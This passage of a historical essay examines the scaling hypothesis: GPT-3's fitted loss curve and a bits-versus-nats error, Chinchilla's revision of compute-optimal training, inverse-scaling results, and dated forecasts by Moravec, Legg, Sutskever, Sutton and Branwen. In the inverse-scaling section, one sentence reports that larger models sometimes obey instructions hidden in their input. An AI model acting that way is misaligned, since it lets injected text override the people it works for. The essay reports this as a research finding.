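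### The GPT-3 curve and a mistake about units

GPT-3 was partly a test of those lines. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. The power law continued for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with at most a slight departure. Branwen gives the fitted line as

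L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where L is the loss and C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second kept up for a day, or about 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. For GPT-3, C is 3,640. Raising 3,640 to the power −0.048 gives about 0.675, and multiplying by 2.57 gives a loss of about 1.73. A thousand times more compute multiplies the loss by 1,000^(−0.048), or about 0.72, which brings it down to about 1.24.

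Anyone who knew GPT-3's compute budget could have used Kaplan and colleagues' January paper to predict the model's loss to within a few percent, four months before the GPT-3 paper appeared. The January paper's formula for well-allocated compute is L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050, which gives a loss of about 1.76 for GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days. The close agreement with the GPT-3 paper's formula is a bit lucky, because the two formulas are based on different test text and count compute slightly differently.

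GPT-3's loss was almost certainly about 25% lower than GPT-2's. The common claim that GPT-3 halved the loss appears to come from mixing two units. Branwen used a base-2 logarithm to convert GPT-2's perplexity of about 10 to a loss of 3.32 bits, then compared that with GPT-3's 1.73. But the 1.73 is almost certainly in nats, which use the natural logarithm, because Kaplan and colleagues state their losses in nats and Brown and colleagues continue the same curve. GPT-2's loss in nats is ln 10, or 2.30, so the fall was from 2.30 to 1.73.

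| | Perplexity | Loss in bits | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | about 10 | 3.32 | 2.30 |
| GPT-3, from the fitted line | about 5.7 | 2.50 | 1.73 |

Even the 25% is rough, since OpenAI probably measured the two models on different text. Perplexity, not loss, came close to halving. The correction matters because Branwen went on to ask what another 30% might bring if a 50% improvement had brought so many new abilities. In consistent units, loss fell by about 25% from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and the next thousandfold increase in compute would lower it by about 28%. If anything, this makes his question more interesting, because the new abilities had come with a smaller fall in loss than he thought.

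The 1.24 figure is less reliable than the 1.73. The formula sets no lower limit on loss, so it must fail somewhere, and Kaplan and colleagues had estimated where. Their recommended amount of data grew so slowly with compute that their compute curve eventually predicted a lower loss than their data curve allowed. The two curves crossed at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a loss of about 1.7 nats, though Kaplan and colleagues thought the compute figure could be off by a factor of ten either way. GPT-3 was already close to that point. The scaling proponents' own paper therefore included a warning that the trend might end soon after GPT-3, and readers who took its formulas seriously had no clear justification for extending them a thousandfold.

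### Chinchilla's correction

The contradiction came from the slow growth of data in OpenAI's recipe, which turned out to be wrong. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must be trained on less text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model about 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. OpenAI followed this advice for GPT-3, and other companies then trained models of up to 530 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens or fewer.

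Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind tested the advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They took the lowest loss any run reached at each level of compute, varied model size at fixed compute to find the best size, and fitted a formula to all the final losses. All three methods gave roughly the same answer, that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, the model should therefore be about 3.2 times larger and be trained on about 3.2 times as much text.

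Hoffmann and colleagues then tested this at large scale by training Chinchilla, which used about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better on 51 of the subjects and worse on four. The comparison was imperfect because Chinchilla also had a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), and the cost of training limited DeepMind to one such pair at full size. Even so, a model a quarter of Gopher's size did better, so size was less important than the earlier advice implied.

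Their fitted formula makes the reason visible:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 1.69 is the estimated lowest possible loss, set by how unpredictable the text itself is. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. For Gopher, limited size adds about 0.05 and limited data about 0.25, for a total of 1.99. For Chinchilla, they add about 0.08 and 0.16, for a total of 1.94. Limited data added five times as much to Gopher's loss as limited size did, so making it larger still would have been a poor use of money. The exact numbers are less certain than they look. For Gopher's compute budget, this third method put the best size at 40 billion parameters, while the first put it at 67 billion.

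Kaplan and colleagues' error came mainly from how they handled the learning rate, which controls how far each training step shifts the parameters. Developers normally lower it gradually so that the model settles by the end of the run. Kaplan and colleagues used a schedule of the same length for every model and read off the loss at points along the way. Partway through a run, the learning rate is still high, so the loss is worse than if the schedule had been set to end there. This made short runs look less useful than they were. At small budgets, the best choice therefore seemed to be a very small model trained for a long time, and the ideal size seemed to grow faster with budget than it really does. They had checked whether the schedule mattered and found that it hardly did for models trained until they stopped improving, but they recommended stopping well before that point. A second reason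 is that many of their models had fewer than 100 million parameters. The true curve bends slightly, so a straight line fitted to small models has the wrong slope for large ones.

The correction is best known as a rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts GPT-3 and Gopher at only one or two. The same ratio works for every compute budget only because the exponents for model size and data are nearly equal, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows. Other researchers have since replicated the roughly equal growth of size and data, according to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), though the best ratio seems to be lower for higher-quality data. Developers now also deliberately exceed 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

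The correction leaves the basic form of Claim 2 intact, since the loss still fell smoothly and Hoffmann and colleagues could predict which model would perform better. But the most practical part of the law, how to divide a budget between model size and training data, was wrong, and for two years the companies that trusted it built models that were too large for their data. Kaplan and colleagues had already noted that Hestness and colleagues found the opposite relation, with the amount of data growing faster than model size. The two groups had not measured quite the same thing, but anyone comparing the papers in January 2020 could see that the division between size and data was unsettled.

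### What the loss did not predict

All these formulas concern loss, but evaluating Claim 3 requires evidence about performance on tasks. Brown and colleagues supplied a good deal of it. Across 42 tests, GPT-3's average score rose fairly smoothly with model size, and it rose faster when the prompt included examples, which suggests that larger models were better at learning from them.

Results on one of the tests, LAMBADA, show how easily a comparison of only two models could mislead readers. The test asks a model to predict the last word of a passage, which requires following the whole passage. In early 2020 the two largest models with published results had 8 billion and 17 billion parameters, and the larger scored only 1.5 percentage points higher. Some researchers took this as evidence that adding hardware and data was not the way forward. GPT-3 then scored 76% without examples, 8 points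 above the previous record, and 86% with them.

Other abilities barely improved with scale until models reached a certain size, then improved sharply. Besides the three-digit sums described earlier, Ganguli and colleagues cite Gopher's scores on MMLU. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, where guessing would get 25%, and the full model scored 60%. In a family of Google models that wrote short programs, the share of working programs rose from 6% to 13% as the size doubled from 68 billion to 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size. GPT-3 does not seem to have memorised its arithmetic. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 three-digit additions from their test and found only 17, and the model's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one.

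Some of this abruptness may come from how researchers measured performance. OpenAI trained no models between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so steady improvement between those sizes would look like a jump. The arithmetic tests also gave no credit for partly correct answers. Suppose a model has to get three digits right and has the same chance with each. If that chance rises from 43% to 93%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 8% to 80%, which is about the change in the actual scores. A finer measure might have shown progress earlier. But a forecaster in 2019 would have had to think of measuring arithmetic digit by digit in a program built to continue web pages, and would not have got that idea from knowing the loss to two decimal places.

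Ganguli and colleagues argue that the predictable fall in loss was enough to make large models a safer investment, because a lower loss usually brings gains on many tasks at once. This gives some support to Claim 4 (investment), since a company could reasonably expect its spending to bring improvements without knowing which ones.

Larger models did worse on some tasks. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, report on the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find such tasks, with up to $250,000 in prizes. They tested the entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind whose training compute spanned five orders of magnitude. In one winning task, the model has to repeat a sentence that contains a spelling mistake, and larger models more often corrected the mistake. In another, the prompt redefines π as 462 and asks a question that depends on the new value.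 A third gives examples in which every good bet happened to win, then asks whether a good bet that lost was worth taking. People found the tasks easy, with at least 98% agreement on the answers.

McKenzie and colleagues trace the failures to four causes. A larger model may repeat a memorised phrase instead of following its instructions, imitate bad reasoning in its training text, solve an easier task that resembles the real one, or pick up the wrong pattern from misleading examples. In each case better text prediction can make the answer worse, so these results don't contradict Claim 2, but they do count against any version of Claim 3 in which every ability improves with size. Such failures were apparently uncommon, since only 11 of the 99 entries in a contest to find them won a prize, and all 11 won the smallest one.

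The trends could also reverse in either direction as models grew, so a steady trend across five model sizes did not establish even the direction of change at a sixth. When Google researchers ran the winning tasks on their larger PaLM models, performance on several of them fell with size at first and then recovered. On a task that tests whether a model obeys instructions hidden in its input, performance improved with size up to a point and then got worse.

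## Who put the scaling hypothesis in writing, and how firmly

Most people who argued early that AI needed far more computing power had no scaling curves to cite. Hans Moravec, then a doctoral student in robotics at Stanford, based his argument on a comparison with the brain. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), he estimated that the computers in AI laboratories were about a million times too weak to match a person.

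He reached that figure in two ways. First, he assumed that the human brain applies about a thousand successive operations to each image it sees and handles ten images a second, which makes 10,000 whole-image operations a second. A PDP-10, the standard laboratory computer, took 160 seconds to do one, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec reduced this to about 100,000 because a program need not apply every operation to every part of an image. His second estimate assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons that can each switch on or off a thousand times a second, in which case it handles about a million times as much information as a PDP-10.

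Moravec then forecast that a million dollars would buy the computing power of a human brain by about 1986. He thought $1,000 would already buy a machine only a little weaker than the PDP-10, and he expected prices to fall a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the next five. But by his own later figures, $1,000 bought a computer roughly equal to one PDP-10 in 1990, so a million dollars that year still bought only about a thousandth of the power he had forecast for 1986.

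Moravec believed that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems and only lacked machines fast enough to run them. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote. His paper did not argue for training large neural networks. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and directed Moravec's laboratory, called the claim about brute-force solutions "simply false" in his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He doubted that the ideas of the time would be enough even with a billion times more computing power, though he allowed that the shortest path to AI might include Moravec's millionfold increase.

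McCarthy's best argument used Moravec's own numbers, by which a PDP-10 could do everything the visual system does to one picture in 160,000 seconds, or less than two days. If computers lacked only speed, Moravec should have been able to show one understanding a single picture very slowly.

That is a good objection to someone who claims to have the program already. It is weaker against learning, because a researcher has to train a network on many pictures and repeat the training each time the design turns out to be wrong. Branwen describes this difficulty in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, a draft for his 2019 newsletter. He thinks researchers could have built impressive neural networks on supercomputers years earlier if they had known the right techniques, but finding those techniques required many failed attempts, and nobody would give them supercomputers for that.

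### Moravec's second forecast, and Legg's

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by scaling up from the retina, whose function researchers understood fairly well. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and motion, ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so matching it would take 100 million MIPS, which Moravec expected home computers to reach before 2030.

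This time he was about right. In 2022, a high-end graphics card for home computers could do nearly 10¹⁴ simple calculations a second, or roughly 100 million MIPS, but only when it could do many similar calculations at once.

Learning also had a much larger place in the 1998 paper. Moravec observed that programmers could write the best programs by hand at 1 MIPS, but that at 100 MIPS a program had so many adjustable settings that a learning procedure could set them better than people could. He expected large computers "at the factory", perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one in a robot, to train once and copy the result into every robot. Companies now train and distribute language models in much the same way. If we count one instruction as one operation, a 100-million-MIPS computer would have needed about a century to train GPT-3, and a factory computer 1,000 times as powerful would have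 needed about five weeks.

He also attributed AI's poor record up to then to a lack of computing power. Computers in general had become about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the machines AI researchers used had stayed at about 1 MIPS. He thought those thirty years of disappointment were therefore weak evidence of what more power would do. The paper comes closer than anything else of its time to Claim 5 (sufficiency), but Moravec gave no probability, and chess was the only area with a curve connecting computing power to ability.

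Shane Legg did give probabilities. In a post on his blog, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) said that the most likely year for human-level AI was 2025, that the average of his distribution was 2028, and that he was 90% confident of a date between 2018 and 2036. He had been predicting 2025 for ten years. He also staked his career on the forecast by co-founding DeepMind in 2010.

Legg rejected Claim 5 in that same post, although people sometimes count him among the early believers in scaling. He thought that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle and that "the main question is whether we can find the right algorithms". He expected neuroscience to supply many of them. He considered the cortex the really hard problem, but hoped that deep belief networks (an early kind of deep neural network) or something similar would solve it within ten years. His dates have proved more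 accurate than his expectations about neuroscience, which contributed very little to the transformer.

In the comments, the researcher Carl Shulman asked how Legg could be 90% confident when equally well-informed people disagreed. Legg answered that he knew very few people who followed neuroscience, AI and computing trends together, and that their estimates were roughly similar to his. He admitted that this was "quite likely a selection bias". Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum as an expert in both AI and cognitive science who disagreed very strongly. In a 2011 interview, Legg gave a 90% chance of human-level AI by 2050, much later than the upper end of his earlier range.

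At the end of 2011 he added a forecast that is easier to check. He expected a "proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a single system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. No such system existed at the end of 2019. The closest was DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could play video games, caption images, chat and control a robot arm. It came out in May 2022, two and a half years late, and it lacked hearing.

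The year Legg considered most likely for human-level AI has passed. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he puts even odds on a system that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports a higher, provisional figure from him. His forecast, first made in 1999, is impressively close, but it was about AI in general, and he did not expect scaling alone to fulfil it.

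### From "guaranteed" to "probably"

Sutskever made the most confident early statement about neural networks themselves. In December 2014, he gave a conference talk on a network with about 380 million parameters that translated English into French. Five such networks together scored 34.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while a conventional system scored 33.3. He concluded that with a very large dataset and a very big network, "success is guaranteed".

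He argued that a neuron can fire only about ten times in a tenth of a second, yet a person can recognise an object in that time. A big network with ten layers should therefore be able to do anything a person can do in a tenth of a second, if it has enough examples with the right answers attached. This is a very strong form of Claim 1 (gains), limited to tasks for which someone has already collected the answers. He did not say that a network trained only to continue text would learn to do other things.

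In a Lex Fridman Podcast interview recorded in January 2020, a few months before GPT-3 appeared, Ilya Sutskever explained why a language model has to be large. He said a small model learns about spaces and capital letters, then common words, then spelling and grammar. It starts to model meaning only when it has little left to gain from those.

He had some evidence for this from OpenAI's work. In 2017 its researchers trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. When they enlarged it from 500 units to 4,000, one unit began to track whether the reviewer liked the product, although nobody had trained it to do so. This is a small example of Claim 3 (breadth).

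Fridman then asked whether bigger models would keep getting better results in language, and Sutskever said, "Probably." He thought it was worth finding out what larger versions of GPT-2 could do, but he was also curious about models that would choose their own training data, as people do. He expected many breakthroughs that would not need a huge amount of compute. GPT-2 had amazed him, even though he thought theory had predicted it.

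One word is limited evidence of what Sutskever thought. OpenAI published its scaling laws that same month and GPT-3 four months later, so he may have been keeping quiet about work in progress. But anyone relying only on his public statements would have heard a qualified yes.

He also judged the doubters of the early 2010s less harshly than many people do now. He told Fridman that ignoring neural networks had been "pretty rational", because they "really did not work on anything" and were the best method for almost no task.

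### What OpenAI was working on from 2016 to 2018

OpenAI's founders seem not to have believed Claim 3 from the start, since they did not concentrate on language models. In June 2016, Sutskever, Greg Brockman, Sam Altman and Elon Musk published a list of technical goals. Besides a way to measure progress, they wanted to build a household robot, an agent that could understand and follow instructions in ordinary language, and a single agent that could play many different games. They expected to have to develop new learning algorithms for conversation and for understanding whole documents.

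OpenAI's use of computing power followed the same pattern. It trained GPT-1 in 2018 on a single machine with eight graphics processors for a month, using just under one petaflop/s-day. By April 2019, its system for the video game Dota 2 had used about 800 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI also spent years training a robot hand to turn a block and then a Rubik's cube. Amodei's memo, which was also not specifically about language models, probably comes from this period.

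OpenAI did learn about scale from the games. When it presented its Dota system in June 2018, it said that researchers in the field, including its own, had generally thought such long games would need fundamentally new methods, and that they had underestimated what existing algorithms could do at sufficient scale.

In the same month, OpenAI announced GPT-1 and noted that a better language model also did better on other tasks, and that it had used little hardware and only a few thousand books. OpenAI therefore saw a lot of room to improve the model with more compute and data. This is a dated, public forecast of Claim 1 with a mild form of Claim 3, and OpenAI acted on it within a year by building GPT-2. But GPT-1 came two and a half years after the company's founding and was one project among several. Even in 2020, *The Scaling Hypothesis* described OpenAI's bet as simple reinforcement learning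 on top of large, simple networks, rather than text prediction alone.

### "The Bitter Lesson" and the replies to it

Many people now treat *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay published in March 2019 by the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton, as the founding text of scaling. Looking back on seventy years of AI research, Sutton (2019) argued that researchers plan as if their computing power were fixed, so they build in their own knowledge of the problem. This helps at first but later holds progress back. Meanwhile, computation gets cheaper, and a general method that can use more of it wins "by a large margin".

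His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge.

The essay appeared a month after GPT-2 but does not mention any language model. It gives no dates, probabilities or curves. Its argument depends on computation becoming cheaper, which is different from Claim 4 (investment). A company persuaded by Sutton could have chosen general methods and waited for prices to fall, because the essay does not recommend spending a hundred times more on one training run.

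It is unclear whether large language models are an example of what Sutton meant by the bitter lesson. He wanted machines that discover things as people do, not machines "which contain what we have discovered", and a model trained on the internet contains a great deal of what people have discovered. In September 2025 he called it "an interesting question" whether these models are a case of the bitter lesson (quoted in Rogers's 2026 lecture slides). He agreed that they use massive computation, but said they are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge.

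The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that people had only moved their ingenuity somewhere else. He wrote that the image networks Sutton praised work because their designers built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. The networks made strange mistakes where designers had not built in such knowledge. One network mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, because it had not learned that stop signs are red in any light.

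Brooks also thought the economics were bad. He argued that only very large companies could pay for such training, that chips were no longer improving at the old rate, and that a self-driving car's computers used 2,500 watts while a brain uses 20. He was right that training would become too expensive for universities. But he concluded that this was "not a sustainable model" for making further progress, and companies have since sustained it even as the cost of a training run rose roughly a hundredfold.

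Max Welling, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered in April 2019 with an essay called "Do we still need models or just more data and compute?" He agreed that compute mattered a great deal, but argued that the right amount of built-in knowledge depends on how much data there is. In Go, a program can generate as many games as it needs, so it needs little help from people. In most of the real world, data run short and a network meets situations unlike those in its training, so human knowledge has to fill the gap. This was a sensible position, but how it applied to language depended on whether the internet held enough text to make data as plentiful for language as for Go, and nobody could answer that with confidence in 2019.

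After GPT-3, some people still gave design most of the credit for progress. *Reflections On The Bitter Lesson*, a blog post from July 2020, argued that most progress had come from inventing structures that could make use of more compute. It argued that no amount of compute would let the plain networks of the 1990s sort photographs well, and that older recurrent networks did far worse than transformers even with much more compute and data. Branwen took nearly the opposite view in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. He thought that recurrent networks would probably have worked too, and that the transformer's advantage was mostly efficiency. In practice the two positions are close, because a design that needs a thousand times less compute can determine whether anyone has the budget to build the model.

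### People who wrote otherwise

Branwen had been a doubter in the 2000s. In the 2019 draft he described changing his mind over years of reading papers after AlexNet, until he saw a "nontrivial possibility" that networks of this kind, with further tweaks and reinforcement learning, would keep scaling to human-level ability. He was used to trusting graphs of trends, but could not remember any for neural networks. "What graph should I have believed," he asked, "or if it didn't exist, why not?"

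After GPT-3 he supported the idea much more firmly. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* he wrote that it had looked more plausible every year since 2010, and he wanted someone to build models 100 to 1,000 times larger. He therefore accepted Claims 1 to 4 and leaned strongly toward Claim 5.

But the essay is a forecast only of what came after GPT-3, and he has edited it since, so not every sentence dates from May 2020. Even in the essay, he wrote that the argument that predicting text could lead to intelligence had "never struck me as convincing". A perfect predictor of text would have to understand the world, but he had seen no guarantee that a real network would come close. It might have needed more text than exists, or kept absorbing facts without ever learning to reason.

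Andrej Karpathy, who later helped found OpenAI and ran Tesla's work on self-driving vision, was a doctoral student when AlexNet's results came out in October 2012. That month he wrote an essay called "The state of Computer Vision and AI: we are really, really far away". In it he discussed a photograph of President Obama secretly pressing his foot on a scale while another man weighs himself, and listed what a computer would need to know to see why it is funny. It would have to recognise the mirrors and the scale, understand that pressing on a scale raises the reading, and realise that the man doesn't know what is happening while the people behind him do. Karpathy was well placed to see what AlexNet had achieved, but he saw no path from it to this kind of understanding. He suspected that a machine would need years of experience in the world and some method of learning that he could barely imagine.

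Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, had a similar view of neural networks in 2008. His essay "Failure By Analogy" made fun of researchers who expect intelligence to emerge from a neural network because the brain is one. His main objection was that nobody would understand such networks well enough to make them safe, and he did not say they could never work. He has since admitted that he misjudged how soon they would succeed, and in 2023 he told Fridman that GPT-4 was a bit smarter than he had expected this technology to become. The admission is a recollection, but it does not flatter him, and the 2008 essay supports it.

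| Who and when | Position, by nearest claim | Stated confidence | What they staked on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | Claim 5 for computing power, with little about learning | Enough power for $1 million by about 1986 | His research |
| Moravec, 1998 | The same, with learning in a larger role | Enough power in home computers before 2030 | His research |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Rejected likeness to the brain as a reason for Claim 5 | Firm, no number | His reputation |
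| Legg, 2009 | Human-level AI is near, but needs new algorithms | 90% for 2018 to 2036 | Co-founded DeepMind |
| Karpathy, 2012 | Doubted Claim 5 | "Really, really far away" | Little |
| Sutskever, 2014 | Claim 1, given labelled data | "Guaranteed" | Co-founded OpenAI a year later |
| Sutton, March 2019 | Claim 1 for general methods in every field | "By a large margin", no dates | His research |
| Brooks and Welling, 2019 | Rejected the step from Claim 1 to Claim 5 | Firm, no numbers | Their research |
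| Sutskever, January 2020 | Claim 1 for language, and part of Claim 3 | "Probably" | His work at OpenAI |
| Branwen, 2020 | Claims 1 to 4, leaning toward Claim 5 | Strong, no overall probability | His reputation |

Nobody in the table stated the strict form of Claim 3 with high confidence before GPT-3 came out, though Sutskever came closest. Hardly anyone mentions Claim 2 (regularity), although Hestness and colleagues had published their power laws in 2017.

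### How one believer's forecasts turned out

In May 2022, Branwen wrote down predictions for the next two years, and he later added notes on how they turned out, which makes them a useful test. In the table below, the outcomes for music, robustness, continual learning, tabular data and public access follow his notes in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*. He left the other predictions unmarked.

| Prediction, May 2022 | Outcome |
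|---|---|
| Training runs costing $10 million would become ordinary | Right |
| Video generation would be the next field to fall, and someone would get around to music | Right: OpenAI showed its video model Sora in February 2024, and the companies Suno and Udio sold music generators |
| Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, would remain the largest model that uses all its parameters on every token | Right, as far as published models show |
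| Neural networks would start to displace older methods on tables of data | "Largely true" in his view, though he admits that specialists deny it |
| The largest vision models would resist deliberately misleading images without special research | Unproven, because researchers dropped the question |
| Models would learn continually as a natural result of scale | Not yet used in practice, though he considers it strongly supported |
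| Self-driving cars would make no major progress | Wrong: by May 2024 Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid driverless rides a week |
| Large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give users direct access to their models | Wrong, and in his words the "most important wrong prediction" |

Branwen predicted the models' abilities well but was wrong about how companies would use them. He had made a similar mistake in the 2020 essay, where he thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their research approach because of GPT-3, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". After ChatGPT, they did. He defends himself by saying that nobody inside or outside OpenAI foresaw how popular a somewhat improved model with a convenient web page would be. That is a fair defence of his failure to foresee ChatGPT's popularity, but he had also predicted that the companies would hold back.

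The score also depends on generous marking. The prediction about continual learning is rated "strongly supported", but many people regard continual learning as one of the main things today's models lack. Other items can't be scored. He wrote that a successor to Gato "may or may not" generalise remarkably, and DeepMind then stopped that line of research to build Gemini. He also gave no probabilities, so nobody can check whether he was right as often as he expected to be.

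### The believers who were wrong

Dated documents are better evidence than memories, but selecting the ones that proved right distorts the record in the same way memory does. If each of 5,000 researchers has a one in a thousand chance of becoming completely convinced of a particular wrong idea, the chance that at least one of them will be is over 99%. Finding Moravec, Legg and Sutskever therefore shows that people could conceive of the scaling hypothesis, but it is very little evidence of how obvious its truth was.

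Other people bet just as heavily on making something else bigger. In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by writing it down as rules. Two years later he estimated that this would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. Cyc's staff eventually wrote millions of rules, but the project never produced general intelligence. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that a detailed simulation of a human brain was possible within ten years, and the European Union later backed a project built around the idea, with a planned budget of about a billion euros. Ten years after his prediction, no such simulation existed. Lenat and Markram were as confident as Sutskever, and they too argued from scale and put their careers into their ideas.

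Branwen argues in a 2019 draft that the supporters of neural networks could not have settled the matter earlier. A very general method does worst when computers are slow and data are scarce, because other methods can make up the difference with built-in human knowledge. It then attracts little money and few researchers, and looks useless until hardware is cheap enough for someone to make it work on a small budget. He thinks this held neural networks back for decades and that no earlier discovery would have changed that.

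He may well be right about neural networks. But supporters of any failed method can say that it only needed more resources, and before about 2012 an outsider had no good way to tell which of them were right. The believers' best argument was that the human brain is a neural network, and Branwen concedes that most artificial ones were a caricature of it.

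## How GPT-2 and GPT-3 were received

Most forecasts came from people who already had a strong interest in the question, but GPT-2 and GPT-3 drew comments from a much wider group, including researchers at other institutions, journalists and hobbyists. These people wrote before anyone knew what larger models would do. Many of the angriest comments were about OpenAI's publicity and had little to do with scaling, which makes the reaction easy to misread.

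### GPT-2 and the argument over its release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but released only a much smaller version, out of concern that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of GPT-1, with more than ten times the parameters and training data. The post also acknowledged that only about half the samples were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, and that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

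OpenAI also wrote in the post that GPT-2 could answer questions, summarise and translate a little without any training for those tasks, and hypothesised that it would do better with more compute and data. In the accompanying paper, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) compared models of four sizes and found that performance across tasks rose with the logarithm of size. So fifteen months before GPT-3, OpenAI had publicly stated a cautious form of Claim 3 (breadth) and published a trend to support it.

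Most of the public argument about GPT-2 was about things other than scaling. According to The Next Web, OpenAI had briefed selected journalists in advance under embargo. The Next Web thought an accurate headline would have been "OpenAI improves machine learning model for text generator", while the Guardian used its headline to tell readers to brace for the robot apocalypse.

Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, criticized the publicity around GPT-2 within days of its announcement in *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019). He called the results "interesting but not surprising" and said one could have expected them within a month or two from any of dozens of strong laboratories. Large pretrained language models such as Google's BERT already dominated natural language processing, and Lipton had trained networks to write fake product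 reviews in 2015. He also reported that Anima Anandkumar, a prominent researcher, had accused OpenAI of using the model's supposed danger as clickbait.

Lipton's "not surprising" is better evidence than most later statements of that kind, because he said it in February 2019, before there was a GPT-3 he could claim to have expected. It shows that a well-informed critic of OpenAI took Claim 1 (gains) for granted. He was also roughly right about the timing, since the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented a similar model, GROVER, at the end of May. But he did not say what a model a hundred times larger would do. The result did startle one of his readers, a scientist in a neighbouring field who had published on machine learning in the 1980s. He replied that he'd had no idea programs could now write such long and coherent passages.

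The dispute over withholding GPT-2 is even weaker evidence of what people thought about scaling, because someone could take either side whatever they expected larger models to do. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient, defended the decision against a plea to publish the code. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

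The November announcement included a survey by Cornell researchers, who had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The version with 355 million parameters scored 6.07, the one with 774 million scored 6.72, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, scored 6.91. OpenAI cited the small increase between the last two as a reason for releasing the full model. From this survey alone, someone could have concluded that the gains from scaling were running out.

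### Doubts about a bigger model, and Scott Alexander's reply

Some people objected to the idea of progress through size. On a forum for deep learning practitioners, a participant in the thread *A new, more powerful model by OpenAI* saw no breakthrough in language understanding, just a bigger model trained on a lot of good text. A commenter in MetaFilter's thread on GPT-2 found it "somewhat depressing that there's no big new idea". This commenter accepted that scaling had worked and was disappointed for that reason.

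A machine learning researcher made a more serious objection in a message to Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex. The researcher called GPT-2 a "brute-force statistical pattern matcher" that blends up the internet and serves it as a slurry. In *GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence*, Alexander (2019) accepted the description but argued that it also applies to people. A careless plagiarist copies a sentence word for word, a more careful one changes a few words, and a still more careful one rebuilds the sentence. The most careful plagiarist understands the idea well enough to express it in any words he likes, which we no longer call plagiarism. Alexander thought that GPT-2 wrote fantasy battles as human authors do, though less well, by reducing many examples to a concept and building a new scene from it.

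Alexander's earlier *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* describes the brain as a machine for predicting its own input. For example, a reader who sees "I'm going to the restaurant to get a bite to" supplies the next word before consciously thinking about it. Alexander admitted that it would be an exaggeration to say prediction is all the brain does.

If GPT-2 and a human author differ only in degree, a sufficiently large successor should close the gap. The essay is therefore an early argument for Claim 3 that leans toward Claim 5 (sufficiency). Its weakness is that it doesn't estimate how fast the gap would shrink with scale, so a reader could accept the argument and still think that closing the gap would take a trillion times more compute. *Implications of GPT-2*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, was bolder. It said it would not be surprising if a later version could imitate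 AI safety researchers well enough to solve their problem for them.

### "A disappointing paper"

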